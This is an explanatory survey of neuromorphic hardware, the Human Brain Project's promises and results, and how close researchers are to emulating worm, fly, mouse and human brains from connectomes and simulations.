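A model with real spikes runs inefficiently on a GPU. In *SymbolicLight V1* (2026), a spiking language model with 194 million weights produced 22.8 tokens a second on an RTX 2080 Ti, while a GPT-2 model of similar size produced 91.5. The spiking model used about three times as much energy per token as the GPT-2 model. The paper gives no estimate for a neuromorphic chip.

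### Objections and the field's replies

In March 2022 Yann LeCun and Bill Dally took the sceptical side in a public debate on neuromorphic computing. LeCun accepted that such chips might process sensor data, but doubted that analogue circuits could support large networks. The brain may have good reasons to use spikes, he said, but "it might not translate to electronics and software" (Physics World's *Experts debate the possible paths to human-like AI* (2022)). Giacomo Indiveri of the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich answered that the chips suit devices that must respond quickly to continuous data using very little power, such as a wristband that monitors the wearer for medical problems.

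A more specific complaint is that some comparisons use weak baselines. *Hardware-Aware Fine-Tuning of Spiking Q-Networks on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Platform* (2025) reports that SpiNNaker2 used 24 times less energy than a GTX 1650 graphics card to balance a simulated pole on a cart. A cheap microcontroller could run a network that small, so most of the GPU's power is wasted. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a GPU used 15 to 18 joules for a simulation, while ordinary CPUs used 2.1 to 2.6 joules. SpiNNaker2 used less energy than either during the simulation itself, but loading the network and exchanging data with the chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as on the CPUs and GPU.

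GPUs have outperformed brain-like chips even at brain simulation. In a 2018 study by James Knight and Thomas Nowotny, cited in *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (2025), GPUs simulated a densely connected model of cortex faster and with less energy than the neuromorphic systems of the time. In 2020, Manchester researchers reported that SpiNNaker could run a cortical model in real time.

Training spiking networks used to be the main technical obstacle. If a neuron's voltage peaks just below its threshold, a tiny increase in a weight usually still produces no spike, so backpropagation computes a gradient of zero and the network has nothing to learn from. Researchers now use a surrogate gradient, which still lets the neuron fire or stay silent in the forward pass but replaces the threshold with a smooth slope in the backward pass.

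In *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies* (Nature Communications, 2025), Dylan Muir and Sadique Sheik argue that this method has made training routine with open-source tools, and that newer digital designs have made it easier to put a trained network on a chip. Both have worked for SynSense, which sells neuromorphic chips, so they have an interest in the field's success. Their case is convincing for small networks that process sound or movement, but there are still few large spiking models worth running.

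Software is improving more slowly. Intel released an open-source framework called Lava with Loihi 2 in 2021, and researchers have since developed a common format for moving spiking networks between different chips. Yet Scholze and colleagues write that the software for running large jobs on Dresden's 5-million-core machine is still under development. They tested a gesture-recognition network on only one second of each roughly six-second recording because the current software could not store more spikes. The network identified 92% of the gestures, compared with 94% for the full recordings on an ordinary computer.

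A review in Nature, *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, responds to the criticism that the field has produced only small demonstrations. Kudithipudi (2025) and 22 co-authors call for much larger systems that more people can use, and acknowledge important challenges "at every level of the stack". According to UTSA (2025), the lead author's university, they expect a range of machines for different uses rather than one standard design. That is realistic, but the variety makes the software problem harder than it was for GPUs, which had one dominant set of tools in CUDA, because each design needs its own compiler and has fewer users to test it.

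### What companies sell in late 2026

The products closest to Indiveri's description are small chips for sensors. The Dutch company Innatera makes Pulsar, a spiking microcontroller that measures 2.8 by 2.6 millimetres. In October 2026 it announced that Analog Devices had put one in a robot's fingertip, where a network of about 200 neurons distinguishes paper, plastic, foam and wood with 98% accuracy. Nexithon Technologies' *Innatera Put a 200-Neuron Brain in a Robot Finger* (2026) reports a 25-fold power saving over a conventional neural chip, though this is the companies' own comparison. It also reports that the engineering firm 42 Technology monitors the condition of machines on 600 microwatts, which two AA batteries could supply for about a year.

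BrainChip, an Australian-listed company, is shipping its AKD1500 chip in production quantities, according to Design & Reuse's *BrainChip Announces Commercial Availability and Production Shipments of AKD1500 Neuromorphic Processors*. In September 2026 BrainChip (2026) added a plug-in card so that developers could try the chip in an ordinary computer. These uses fit Xu and colleagues' finding that neuromorphic chips save energy most reliably in always-on sensors, where the data are naturally sparse. For example, a spiking chip connected to a microphone in a quiet room has almost nothing to process.

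Larger machines are mostly used for research. SpiNNcloud, the Dresden company that sells SpiNNaker2 systems, changed its name to Sparxity in October 2026 and now presents its product as hardware for sparse AI models. It reports 70,000 chips, 12 installed racks, 30 customers and $90 million in funding (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*). Dresden's university machine has 35,000 chips in eight racks, so it may account for half of those chips and most of those racks. Loihi 2 remains a research chip, and no company is publicly known to serve a leading language model on neuromorphic hardware.

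The market for brain-like chips is tiny. The research firm Yole estimated worldwide sales of neuromorphic sensors and processors at $28 million in 2024, according to *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence*. TechInsights' 2025 figure for sales of all AI processors and accelerators was almost 8,000 times as large. Yole forecasts neuromorphic sales of $822 million by 2029, which would require them to nearly double every year.

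## What did the Human Brain Project promise and deliver?

The Human Brain Project, a European research programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, helped to pay for SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. Its most famous goal was to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer. The idea came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), who had started by simulating a tiny piece of rat brain.

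### The Blue Brain Project

Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at EPFL in 2005, with a Blue Gene supercomputer from IBM. He wanted to build a piece of rat cortex in software, cell by cell. Nobody had a connectome of that tissue, so his group estimated the wiring from samples.

The researchers recorded neurons in slices of young rats' brains and sorted them by shape and firing pattern. Software then filled a virtual block of tissue with copies of these cells, matching the measured density of each type in each layer. Next, it found where one cell's outgoing branches passed close to another's incoming branches. A real brain has synapses at only some of these places, so the software kept just enough to match measured averages, such as the number of synapses between two connected cells. Finally, it gave each synapse the strength and timing typical of the two cell types it connected, using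 estimates for pairs that nobody had measured.

Markram's group published the result in the journal *Cell* in October 2015, as *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. The block measured 0.29 cubic millimetres and contained about 31,000 neurons of 207 types. The neurons had 8 million connections, fewer than 1% of those possible, made up of 37 million synapses. A human brain has almost 3 million times as many neurons.

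The simulation reproduced the results of a range of laboratory experiments, although the group had not adjusted it to fit each one. When the researchers changed the simulated calcium level, the neurons switched between firing together and firing irregularly. In *The Mountains are in labor and bring forth a mouse*, Jaeger (2015) contrasted the tiny block with Markram's earlier talk of simulating a whole human brain.

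Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky*, raises the more serious objection that sparse firing and travelling waves of activity also arise in models with much less biological detail, so producing them is weak evidence that this model is right. He cites a review by Christof Koch and Michael Buice, who found that some of the main results probably did not depend on the fine structure of the circuit. The factors that controlled how easily the network fired came partly from much simpler formulas for how synapses release their chemical signals.

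Frégnac adds that the same spikes can have different causes. Suppose one neuron receives 10 units of excitation and 4 of inhibition, while another receives 6 of excitation and none of inhibition. Both have a net input of 6 and may fire identically. If a drug halves the inhibition, the first neuron's net input rises to 8 while the second's stays at 6. A model that matches only the spikes could therefore fail when conditions change.

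The group later extended its method to 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex. By 2021, according to Frégnac, Blue Brain had moved its target date to 2050. Blue Brain ended in December 2024, and the non-profit Open Brain Institute took over its models and software.

### The promise and the money

In a 2009 talk, Markram said that scientists could simulate all the neurons and 100 trillion synapses of a human brain within ten years, and that the result might be conscious. In Scientific American (2012), he argued that taking the brain apart had taught researchers a great deal but could not by itself explain how the brain works, so they also had to build one. According to Horizon 2020 Projects' *Thinking of the future*, he planned to measure selected data and predict the rest, as Blue Brain did.

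The European Commission was then setting up a competition for "flagship" projects worth at least €1 billion each, partly to help European industry catch up with the United States in computing. Scientific American's 2015 investigation *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reports that a jury of 25 experts, whose names the Commission kept secret, chose the winners. The jury included at least one neuroscientist, along with experts from other fields. In January 2013 the Commission announced that the winners were the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene, a very thin form of carbon.

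The project's official aims were more cautious than Markram's talk. CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, lists the goal as understanding the human brain and its diseases "and ultimately to emulate its computational capabilities". This goal has no deadline and doesn't require whole-brain emulation, since a machine could match those capabilities in some other way. Markram still said publicly that within a decade the project would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells.

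Much of the €1 billion headline budget was also not guaranteed. The Commission planned to provide about €430 million, according to *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014). Most of the rest depended on scientists raising money from national governments and other sources. By its close, the project had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023, first published in Nature). The Commission therefore paid nearly all of its planned share, and most of the shortfall was in funding from other sources. Even so, the project was one of the largest research projects the EU had ever funded, with more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries.

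### The open letter of 2014

The project began in October 2013 under a three-person executive committee of Markram, Richard Frackowiak and Karlheinz Meier. Within months they planned to remove cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception, memory and thought, from the core programme, and eighteen laboratories left.

On 7 July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), and over 800 eventually signed it. They objected to the project's narrow scientific approach and the quality of its management. They asked the Commission to provide a transparent review or, if it could not, to spend the money on ordinary research grants. They also pledged not to apply for the partner projects that were supposed to bring in about half of the budget.

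Their scientific objection was mainly about timing. Peter Dayan of University College London called the attempt to build a large-scale simulation "radically premature" (PBS's *Scientists say Human Brain Project doomed, threaten boycott*). Frégnac and Laurent argued that a simulation is useful only if data constrain it and it tests a precise hypothesis, and that the project had no detailed connectome, no common format for combining data from different laboratories and no stated hypotheses.

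Supporters replied that biologists had also criticised the Human Genome Project, which went on to succeed. Frackowiak compared the Human Brain Project to CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Both comparisons are weak. As Frégnac and Laurent point out, the genome project had a well-defined goal and faced mostly technological obstacles, and CERN's shared instruments collect new data to test existing theories. The Human Brain Project planned mainly to process data that laboratories already had, and it had no comparable theory to test.

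### The change of course

In March 2015 two separate reviews supported much of the criticism. The Commission's reviewers asked for simpler, fairer and more transparent decisions, and told the project to avoid "at all costs creating unrealistic expectations" (The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*).

The other review came from a mediation committee of 27 scientists led by Wolfgang Marquardt of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre that was also a partner in the project. All but two members backed the committee's report. They called the project "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain", according to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015), and thought it had promised too much for medicine. They fully supported the project's work on databases, software and mathematical models.

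The mediators also found serious conflicts of interest. Markram and two other scientists controlled the board that distributed the money, and their own projects received some of it. Markram belonged to all the advisory boards while reporting to them. The mediators also warned that EU funding had fallen, the scientific goals were widening and national agencies were reluctant to join, as Research Professional News reported.

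The board of directors had already voted on 26 February to disband the executive committee (Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015)). A larger board replaced it, and cognitive neuroscience returned to the core programme through an open call for new teams. In October 2015 the Commission signed an agreement that guaranteed funding until at least 2019, subject to further reviews. Katrin Amunts, a neuroscientist at Jülich who specialised in brain mapping, took over as scientific leader in 2016.

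The project then concentrated on tools that other scientists could use. In 2016 it opened six platforms, including ones for brain simulation, high-performance computing and robotics. In its last three years it combined them into one service called EBRAINS.

### Results against the original aims

The project's brain atlas is one of its clearest successes. Researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and combined digital images of the slices into three-dimensional maps of more than 200 areas. Because brains differ, the atlas gives the probability that a point lies in a certain area. If it does in seven out of ten brains, the probability is 70%. The mapping revealed six previously unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex. However, the atlas does not show which neurons connect to which, so it cannot provide the wiring for a simulation of individual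 cells.

The project met its aim of building a shared computing infrastructure, EBRAINS, which gives researchers access to the atlas, more than 1,000 datasets, about 160 software tools and time on supercomputers. Few people used the project's original platform for analysing patient data across hospitals. In March 2023 the Commission turned down a €38 million application to keep EBRAINS running. It then reopened the call and awarded the money in January 2024, for work until 2026.

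The most promising medical result is a model of an individual patient's epilepsy. Some patients who don't respond to drugs can have surgery, but the surgeon must know where the seizures start. Viktor Jirsa of Aix-Marseille University and his colleagues use scans to map the patient's brain regions and the nerve fibres between them. They model each region with equations that can produce seizure-like activity, then adjust the equations' parameters until the model matches recordings from electrodes in the patient's brain. The adjusted parameters indicate which regions are likely to start the seizures.

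The EPINOV trial, which began in 2019 and recruited 356 patients in France, tests whether these models make surgery more successful. It had reported no results by July 2024, so the method was then plausible but unproven. The method also draws little on the plan to simulate every cell. If a model divides the brain into 200 regions, each region's equations represent over 400 million neurons on average.

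The original aim for neuromorphic computing was to build machines that could learn and evolve like the brain. The project fell well short of this, but it did useful work on SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, two systems that existed before it began. It paid for much of the software that opened them to outside users and supported their second generations.

The project did not simulate a whole human brain cell by cell. One of its largest cell-level models covers CA1, a part of the hippocampus that is important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. The human brain has about 17,000 times as many neurons. Its researchers also simulated activity across the whole brain, but with models that treat large populations of neurons as single units.

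### The Commission's assessment and the critics

In September 2024 the Commission published a very favourable expert assessment of the project. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the project contributed significantly to understanding the brain and had a "transformative impact" on several fields.

Helmholtz's *Successful Pioneering Work* (2024), which carries a Jülich press release, describes the five panellists as independent scientists. They came from outside the project, but the Commission department that had set up the flagship competition appointed them, and all five had taken part in earlier reviews of the project. They drew their evidence mainly from the project's own reports, the Commission's reviews and interviews with people in the project. The three interviewees they name, Amunts, Jan Bjaalie and Steve Furber, all worked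 on it.

The assessment gives several measures of success:

| Measure | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | 9 of 15 targets exceeded | The project chose the indicators |
| Publications | More than 3,000 | The total does not show how many served the main aims |
| Patents | 92 applications, 12 granted | About 35 were still awaiting a decision |
| New companies | 12 | At least 15 of the project's 35 marketable results needed a better business model |
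| EBRAINS users | 8,475 from about 1,500 institutions | The count may include people who logged in only once |

These figures are reasonable measures of a research infrastructure, which Pipa and colleagues define as the project's specific objective, but they don't show how closely a simulation matches a brain.

The critics judge the project by what it added to the understanding of the brain. Fred Wolf of the University of Göttingen told Scientific American in 2023 that he would expect a ten-year project to produce a conceptual breakthrough, and that this one had not. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, said it never had a list of reasonable questions to answer. Frégnac, who was a member of the project, called its output "fragmented and mosaic-like".

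The critics weren't neutral either, since Wolf and Hansel had signed the open letter and Frégnac had attacked the project in 2014. John Ngai, who runs the American BRAIN Initiative, defended large projects that gather data without first setting a hypothesis, and called EBRAINS a valuable tool.

The panel agreed with the critics about fragmentation more than its conclusions suggest. Pipa and colleagues write that early research on cognition produced no major breakthroughs and had few links to the rest of the project. They found the work on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented", and said that the project had never developed a successful overall strategy for its robotics research. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the project was for. The project built tools and a research community, but it did not produce a unified account of the brain.

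### Missing data, poor management and overpromising

Better management could not have provided the missing data. Blue Brain's statistical method gives typical connections between types of cell, not the particular connections in an individual brain, so it would produce the same model for two rats that had learned different mazes. The 2015 reconstruction also left out the long-term changes in synapses that allow an animal to learn. Pipa and colleagues write that neuroscientists had many measurements of these changes but no comprehensive theory to connect them.

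Slow simulation made learning even harder to study. According to Pipa and colleagues, a supercomputer typically needs several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network of individual neurons. At five minutes per second, simulating a day of learning would take 300 days.

The management failures were avoidable. The American BRAIN Initiative met similar scepticism in 2013. Its organisers paused it, appointed 15 experts and let neuroscientists shape the programme in public workshops. Andreas Herz, a member of the mediation committee, blamed the EU's decision-making more than the Human Brain Project itself. But the graphene flagship came out of the same competition and caused little controversy, which suggests that the selection process did not make a dispute inevitable. The graphene flagship shared power more widely, though its goal of developing a known material was also much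 easier to agree on.

The competition for funding encouraged exaggerated promises. Christoph Ebell, the project's executive director in 2015, told Scientific American that politicians wanted an exciting project and that applicants kept promising more because so much money was at stake. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved, doubts that the project would have won funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the project could only get funded by making a promise that would later make it look like a failure.

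Frégnac argues that the ten-year deadline was also convenient. Funders could expect a result within that time, but it was too short to achieve the goal, so the organisers could later blame a lack of money or cooperation. Once the Commission had spent hundreds of millions of euros, it also had a strong reason to call the outcome a success.

### What the project shows about brain emulation

The Human Brain Project was not a fair test of whole-brain emulation. It began moving away from simulating a whole brain within 18 months of its launch, and it spent much of its money on brain maps, software, medicine and robotics. It never tried to record a brain's complete wiring. Its results therefore cannot show whether a model with an accurate connectome and realistic learning rules would behave like the original brain.

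The project is good evidence against Markram's timetable. In 2013 researchers lacked the wiring data, a theory of learning and fast enough computers, and ten years later they still lacked all three for the human brain. The project also shows that models can become medically useful without simulating individual cells, which weakens one practical argument for emulating a brain in full detail.

Markram compared his goal to landing on the moon. Frégnac replies that the moon programme had a clear test of success, the safe return of the astronauts, and that it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a simulated brain.

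## How close is anyone to emulating a brain?

Nobody has yet built a model that reproduces an animal's full range of behaviour from its nervous system, even for a worm with 300 neurons. The most complete working models are of the fruit fly, and they reproduce only a few of its behaviours. How much work remains depends on how much biological detail an emulation needs, which is still as open a question as it was when Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a plan for the field in *Whole Brain Emulation*.

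### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed scanning a particular brain in great detail and building a software model from the scan. They argued that this would not require understanding how the whole brain works. A database of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment might be enough. Similarly, a program that emulates an old games console reproduces what the processor does to the bits in memory without simulating the electronics, and its author need not know how any of the games work.

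No model could follow a real brain exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors may grow until the model and the brain do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. Such a model would drift from the original but still behave as the original might have done.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. A single Nvidia B300 GPU exceeds the lowest figure in 16-bit arithmetic. The highest would take more than 500 billion copies of El Capitan, a US supercomputer that performs 1.7×10¹⁸ operations a second. The storage estimates range from about 600 terabytes to two trillion times as much.

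### Recording activity and mapping structure

The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues measures progress since the roadmap in three areas: recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and running models. The table shows how many neurons researchers can record at once.

| Method | In 2008 | In 2025 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | A few hundred | Several thousand | They reach only a small part of a large brain |
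| Calcium imaging | A few thousand | About a million, in mouse cortex | Usually too slow to separate single spikes |
| Voltage imaging | Hundreds | Tens of thousands | Weak signals and short recordings |

Calcium imaging uses genetically altered neurons that glow when calcium flows into them, as it does after a spike. It typically takes between 1 and 30 images a second, while a spike lasts about a millisecond. The amount of data researchers can capture, counting both the number of neurons and the speed of recording, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Even so, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time, whether or not the recording could distinguish single spikes.

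Mapping has advanced further. Researchers preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step known as proofreading. The estimated cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm connectome, in 2025 dollars, to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Faster microscopes and AI tracing account for most of the fall.

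Even $100 per neuron is too expensive for a large brain. The 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion, and the 86 billion of a human would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also bigger and more tangled than those of a young fish, and proofreading the local branches of one large neuron in mouse cortex takes about 40 hours. But this cost may soon drop sharply. A 2025 AI system called PATHFINDER sped up proofreading 84-fold on high-quality images.

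### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, was the first animal to have its connectome mapped. The biologist John White and his colleagues published the map in 1986 after about 15 years of work, using pieces of five different worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms and found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex.

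Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for forty years, but no one has emulated its brain. OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, simulates the worm from its ion channels up to its muscles. Few of those channels had been measured in worms, so the project used values from other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but it cannot yet learn or find its way by smell or temperature.

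A 2024 model called BAAIWorm went further by connecting 136 detailed neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles and feeding information about the body's surroundings back to the neurons. The simulated worm moves towards a chemical in zigzags, as real worms do. The model completes the loop from sensing to movement, but only for this one behaviour. The team checked only five of the neurons against direct electrical recordings. They used an optimisation program to set the synapses' properties so that the network matched recorded activity, and many other settings might have matched it equally well.

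The best evidence that a wiring map alone is not enough to emulate a brain also comes from the worm. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, partly because neurons release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch. The worm's genes encode more than 300 such signalling molecules, called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes them.

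Another approach leaves out the wiring. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held for up to about 20 seconds. Extending them to two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, about 30 times as many.

### The larval zebrafish

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent head, so a microscope can see nearly its whole brain while it is alive. The ZAPBench dataset covers more than 70,000 neurons in one fish over two hours, but at only about one image a second, roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. Voltage imaging has reached 200 images a second, but only for a quarter to a third of the neurons and so far in a single fish.

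The fish's connectome is less advanced. Several groups have imaged whole fish brains, and in September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome of the ZAPBench fish in about a year. With both wiring and activity from the same animal, researchers could test how well the wiring predicts the activity.

A small trial of this idea has worked. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the part of a fish's brainstem that holds the eyes steady and turned the synapse counts into a simple model. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. But the circuit is only a small part of the brain, and the model also relied on earlier knowledge of which cells excite and which inhibit.

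### A fly model with one fitted number

The fruit fly is the largest animal with a finished connectome of its adult brain. Proofreading the connectome took 33 person-years. Shiu and colleagues used it to build the simplest working model they could.

All 127,400 neurons in the model are the leaky integrate-and-fire neurons described earlier, with the same threshold, time constant and delay. The effect of one spike depends only on how many synapses join the two neurons and on whether the sender excites or inhibits:

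input to the receiving neuron = W × (+1 or −1) × number of synapses

The sign of a connection depends on which chemical the sending neuron is predicted to release. Acetylcholine excites the target neuron, while GABA and glutamate inhibit it. If an excitatory neuron makes 20 synapses onto a target and an inhibitory neuron makes 5, one spike from each gives the target a net input of 15W, where W is the strength of one synapse.

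The team fitted only one number, W, which is the same for every synapse in the brain. They chose it to match one known response. When the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the feeding tube, should fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

The researchers then activated the model's taste neurons, and the neurons that sense movement of the antennae, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Some experiments recorded which neurons became active. Others silenced a neuron to see whether the fly needed it for feeding or grooming, or switched it on with light to see whether it could trigger the behaviour by itself. The model's predictions matched the experiments in 91% of 164 comparisons. The simulations also suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibits feeding, which was not previously known.

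That is a remarkable result for a model with one fitted number, and good evidence that the wiring determines much of how these two circuits work. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the brain, because biologists already knew the feeding and grooming circuits well and W was fitted to the feeding circuit. The 91% also depends on which neurons the team tested. If most of them play no part in feeding, a model that always predicted "no effect" would score well too.

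Flies may also suit this method better than mammals. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar across individuals and that their wiring drives their function, whereas mammalian cortex gets much of its function from learning.

### What a connectome leaves out

A simulation needs much more than a connectome's synapse counts. The last column shows how Shiu and colleagues dealt with each gap.

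| Missing information | Why it matters | Assumption in the fly model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and delay of each synapse | One strong synapse may do more than several weak ones | All synapses are equal |
| Electrical properties of each cell | They set how much input makes a neuron fire | All neurons are identical |
| Slow chemical signals | They regulate feeding, aggression and sleep | Dopamine and serotonin simply excite; no neuropeptides |
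| Gap junctions (direct electrical links) | Signals can pass without a chemical synapse | None exist |
| Learning rules | Experience changes the connections | Connections never change |

The model's neurons are also silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a real brain is active all the time.

Researchers can sometimes fill these gaps by training a model on a task. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the fly's visual system. They adjusted the properties of each type of cell and connection until the network could detect motion in films. The T4 and T5 cells in the trained network responded to particular directions of movement, as they do in real flies. When the team altered the wiring or swapped excitation and inhibition, the network did much worse. This approach works for vision because the task is clear, but it is harder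 to say what task a model of a whole brain should be trained on.

Direct measurement would be more reliable, but a fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs. Dean Pospisil and colleagues suggest measuring only the pairs that share a synapse, which number about 2 million, or 0.01% of the total. The worm experiments give some reason to doubt the plan's assumption that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other.

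Better images could also reveal more than the number of synapses. In mouse cortex, Simone Holler and colleagues found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a gel so that synapses are visible under an ordinary microscope. Researchers have used it to label about 20 proteins in one sample, but no one has yet labelled a whole mammalian brain this way.

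### The male fly, Eon's fly and Doom

On 3 September 2026, *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which Google made with the HHMI Janelia research campus and other partners. An earlier version had been public since 2025. The finished map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

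The new map, unlike the one Shiu and colleagues used, includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. This cord contains the neurons that move the legs and wings, so a simulation can now follow a signal from the eye through the brain to those neurons and on to a virtual body.

Eon Systems, a start-up in which Philip Shiu holds equity, had put a simulated fly brain in a virtual body in March 2026, before the finished map came out. It connected a brain model based on Shiu's to an existing simulation of a fly's body, and showed the fly walking, grooming and feeding. The brain model received signals from the virtual world, and its activity selected the fly's actions. But the older brain map doesn't include the nerve cord, so Eon's engineers had to decide which brain neurons control which actions, and separate software moved the legs. The fly is a good demonstration of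 a complete loop between brain, body and environment, but it can't show that a real fly's nervous system would produce those leg movements.

The male map then set off the much less careful projects that Mineault examined. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that by the Monday after Google's announcement, programmers were showing the connectome playing the video games Doom and Super Mario 64. Most of the projects whose source code Mineault could find do not close the loop from sensing to movement. The programmer who made the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on one track and fails on others. It makes little use of what it sees, so it has largely memorised the moves. Mineault writes that a full loop in an intact connectome "remains a research-grade problem".

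One way to check such claims is to shuffle the wiring. If a program plays Doom just as well after its neurons' connections are shuffled, its success doesn't depend on the fly's specific wiring. Popular AI describes an October 2026 paper that ran this test on two artificial cognitive tasks, keeping each neuron's number of connections the same. The real wiring performed better than the shuffled versions. Another study found no consistent advantage for fly wiring in hashing, which converts data into short codes. Fly wiring may help with some artificial tasks, but neither study tested whether the network behaves like a fly.

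### Mice and humans

The mouse is the best-studied mammal, but the most detailed map of its brain covers only a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole. The MICrONS project recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in this area before mapping it. The map has about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and by January 2025 people had proofread the outgoing fibres of just over 1,700 neurons. One current project aims to image a volume ten times as large.

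Optical microscopes may never be able to record from every neuron in a mouse. Brain tissue scatters light, so they can pick out single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines activity in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then applying those rules to a mouse connectome. The plan is sensible, but it works only if the rules also hold in a mammal, and nobody has tested that yet.

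Data on the human brain are far scarcer. The largest synapse-level map also covers about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, 104 of which had been proofread when the map was released. The best recordings of individual neurons come from patients having brain surgery. A single probe can pick up about a hundred cells for 10 to 20 minutes.

Imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Compression can already reduce such images up to 128-fold, which would leave around 20 million terabytes.

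### Large simulations and their simplifications

Supercomputers can nevertheless run models with as many neurons as a human brain. The last column shows how long each model takes to simulate one second of activity.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, Japan | 578 |
| Digital Twin Brain, human (2023) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
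| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, Japan | About 32 |

The mouse model comes from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki's group in Tokyo, which also built the cerebellum model. It has the fewest neurons but the most detail. It divides each neuron into many compartments, so voltage can differ between branches, whereas the two human models treat each neuron as a single point. No connectome of the mouse cortex exists, so the model's wiring is based on measured averages and maps of the links between regions, much as in the Blue Brain reconstruction. The model leaves out learning, slow chemical signals and detailed sensory input.

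The Digital Twin Brain, from a team in China, is built from even less data. Its designers used brain scans to set the density of neurons and the probability of a connection between blocks of tissue three millimetres wide, but the connections are otherwise random. The model also has too few connections. The human neocortex alone has about 164 trillion synapses, more than three times as many as the whole model.

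The team adjusted the model to match a person's brain scans and reached a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. A scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so this match cannot show that individual neurons behave correctly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe human-scale models mainly as feasibility studies. Running these models is a real achievement and is evidence that computers can handle a simulation of that size, but it is not evidence that anyone knows what the model should contain.

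### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

The table uses Zanichelli and colleagues' per-neuron estimates for a mouse brain and extends them to a human brain. It compares both with the memory (288 GB) and peak 16-bit speed of an Nvidia B300.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Operations a second, in real time | 2×10¹³ to 3×10¹⁴ | 3×10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ |
| Memory (terabytes) | 1 to 2 | 1,300 to 2,600 |
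| B300s needed for the arithmetic | 1 | 12 to 150 |
| B300s needed for the memory | 4 to 8 | 4,500 to 9,000 |

The lower figures assume point neurons, and the higher figures assume neurons with five compartments. A model with hundreds of compartments per neuron, or one that could form lasting memories, would need more of every resource.

No simulation gets near a GPU's peak speed, because most of the work cannot use the tensor cores. But even at a tenth of the peak, a human model would need at most about 1,500 GPUs for its arithmetic, far fewer than it would need for memory. Memory also seems to have constrained the Digital Twin Brain. Its GPUs had 16 GB each, or 224 terabytes in total, which leaves less than five bytes per synapse.

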